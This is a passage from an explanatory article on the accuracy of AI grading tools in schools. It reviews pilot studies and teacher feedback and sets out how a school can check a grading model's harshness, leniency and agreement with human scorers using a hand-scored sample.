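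A marine biology teacher complained that the tool scored some students out of 20 on an assignment worth 10 points. An engineering teacher said it "took points off for things not in the rubric". An English teacher's students were confused when warm comments came with a low score, and asked whether the grade was accurate.

"Strong acceptance" overstates how teachers received the comments. Only 13 of the 19 teachers returned the survey. Of these, 57 percent found the comments clear and useful to teachers, students or both, 24 percent found them vague or unhelpful, and 18 percent found them incorrect or misleading. Teachers were more positive in discussions and interviews, where they called the comments a good first draft.

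In this pilot, the researchers spoke only to teachers, who said that students liked the speed but did not want a grade from AI alone. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) reports similar views from students themselves. Some trusted an automatic grader for practice but wanted a person to check real grades. Staff on their course already checked automatic scores in exams, which may have influenced these answers.

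If teachers value a model's comments but distrust its scores, they could hide the scores from students. Tian and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which sixth-graders who received only comments were more motivated and did better work than those who received grades, with or without comments. Hiding the scores would not remove the scoring errors, though, because a model that wrongly marks a step as missing is likely to write a comment explaining that step.

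### Whether teachers correct the errors

The argument for accepting lower agreement depends on scoring errors being corrected, and there is little evidence about how often that happens. In the Washington pilot, teachers were supposed to review the AI's work before returning their own comments and grades. The logs that Tian and colleagues analysed recorded submissions, resubmissions and whether teachers returned feedback through the platform, so they don't show how often teachers changed a score. More than 60 percent of teachers used the AI's rubrics, mostly with minor changes, and none reported making major ones.

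Teachers could let students read the AI's comments and resubmit straight away. That is the main attraction of instant feedback, but a student may then act on an AI mistake before the teacher sees and corrects it. On average, 8.7 percent of students submitted work more than once.

Finding every scoring error would take away most of the time saved. If a model scored 150 quiz answers with 90 percent accuracy, 15 of the scores would be wrong, and the teacher would have to check every answer to find them all. Henkel and colleagues estimated that teachers would need at least 11 hours to mark the Carousel answers, or about 23 seconds each. At that rate, checking 150 answers would take almost an hour.

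A quicker approach is to read only the answers that the model rejected. This catches correct answers marked wrong but misses incorrect answers marked correct, so it would find none of the lenient model's errors. Relying on student complaints has the same limitation, since students have little reason to question a score that is too high.

Even the mathematics study has this gap. Two educators reviewed only the answers that Rori's software had not accepted, so they could hardly have found any wrong answers marked as right, and Henkel and colleagues report that they found none.

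To test how often teachers catch scoring errors, researchers could raise or lower a few scores at random, with the teachers' consent to the study, and count how many of each the teachers correct. Until someone does this, a school would be safer assuming that most errors reach students, especially scores that are too high.

### Checking a model locally

A school can learn more from its own students' answers than from published agreement figures. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses* (Rubin and Grissom, 2026) provides a useful procedure, although its data come from aspiring school principals in Tennessee rather than students. Of the 200 participants, 188 wrote a short answer about which of two teachers they would hire, and 124 answered an interview question about recruitment. Trained people and six models scored the responses with the same rubrics.

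Rubin and Grissom used a quarter of the responses to develop their prompts and tested the models on the rest. Each model scored every response ten times, because the average was fairly stable by then. They compared this average with the average human score using the intraclass correlation (ICC). For the quality of reasoning in the written answers, the best models reached an ICC of 0.74, while the ICC among human scorers was 0.79. All six models also gave higher average scores for reasoning than people did.

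A school should copy the separation of prompt-writing and testing, but score the test answers the way it will score real ones. If the classroom tool scores each answer once, testing it on an average of ten runs will make it look more reliable than it is.

Their advice on sample size needs more caution. They found that hand-scoring 6 to 15 percent of the 141 written answers, or 8 to 21 answers, was enough to bring the ICC within 10 percent of its value for the full set. But each of these ICCs was an average over 50 random samples, and a school will draw only one. If the true ICC is 0.70, a single sample of 14 answers could easily give an ICC from 0.3 to 0.9, while a sample of 100 would usually give one between 0.58 and 0.79.

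For a five-question quiz, 40 complete quizzes chosen at random would be a reasonable start. That makes 200 answers, or a little over an hour's marking for each scorer. Complete quizzes are better than scattered answers because they show how many students would get a different result from the model than from a teacher. Two teachers should score them independently, without seeing the model's scores, and then settle their disagreements. A teacher working alone could score some of the answers again a few weeks later to check their own consistency.

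The school can then calculate five figures.

| Figure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Share of right answers that the model rejected | Harshness |
| Share of wrong answers that the model accepted | Leniency |
| Average model score minus average human score | Whether errors will add up over a quiz |
| Kappa, or QWK if there is partial credit, for each question | Whether the model can tell better answers from worse ones |
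| Students whose quiz result changed | The effect on the teacher's decision |

The teachers' agreement with each other should be reported alongside the kappas. The kappas will be rough with only 40 answers per question, and the other figures will be imprecise too. If the model accepted 20 of 100 wrong answers, its true acceptance rate for such answers is probably between 13 and 29 percent. If four of 40 students got a different result, the true share could be from 4 to 23 percent. These estimates are precise enough to detect a seriously lenient model, but not to choose between two good ones.

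The sample is also too small to check fairness for small groups. Rubin and Grissom tested whether differences in scores by race or sex were different for the models than for human scorers, and found few clear differences. But only about 13 percent of their participants were not White, so they could have missed sizeable differences. A school with few English learners would need to add more of their answers to the sample.

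After the check, teachers still need to choose which answers to read. Rubin and Grissom recommend reading those that get different scores when the model scores them more than once. They found the models' stated confidence less useful, because about nine in ten confidence ratings were between 0.6 and 1. A model can also make the same mistake every time, which repeated scoring would not reveal. Reading a few randomly chosen answers each week, including some marked right, would help catch those mistakes.

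The school should repeat the check when it changes the model, the prompt, the rubric or the type of question. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) recommends testing models on the specific task and scoring each piece of work in a separate session, so that earlier work can't influence later scores. The provider may also update the model on its own. If the school keeps its 200 hand-scored answers, it can run them through the new version in minutes and compare the results.

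Each new question needs its own set of human-scored answers to check the model against, because a model that scores answers about photosynthesis well may make mistakes on a question about forces. A small sample can reveal an obvious fault but can't rule one out. Even if a model makes no mistakes on 30 answers, its true error rate could be almost 10 percent.
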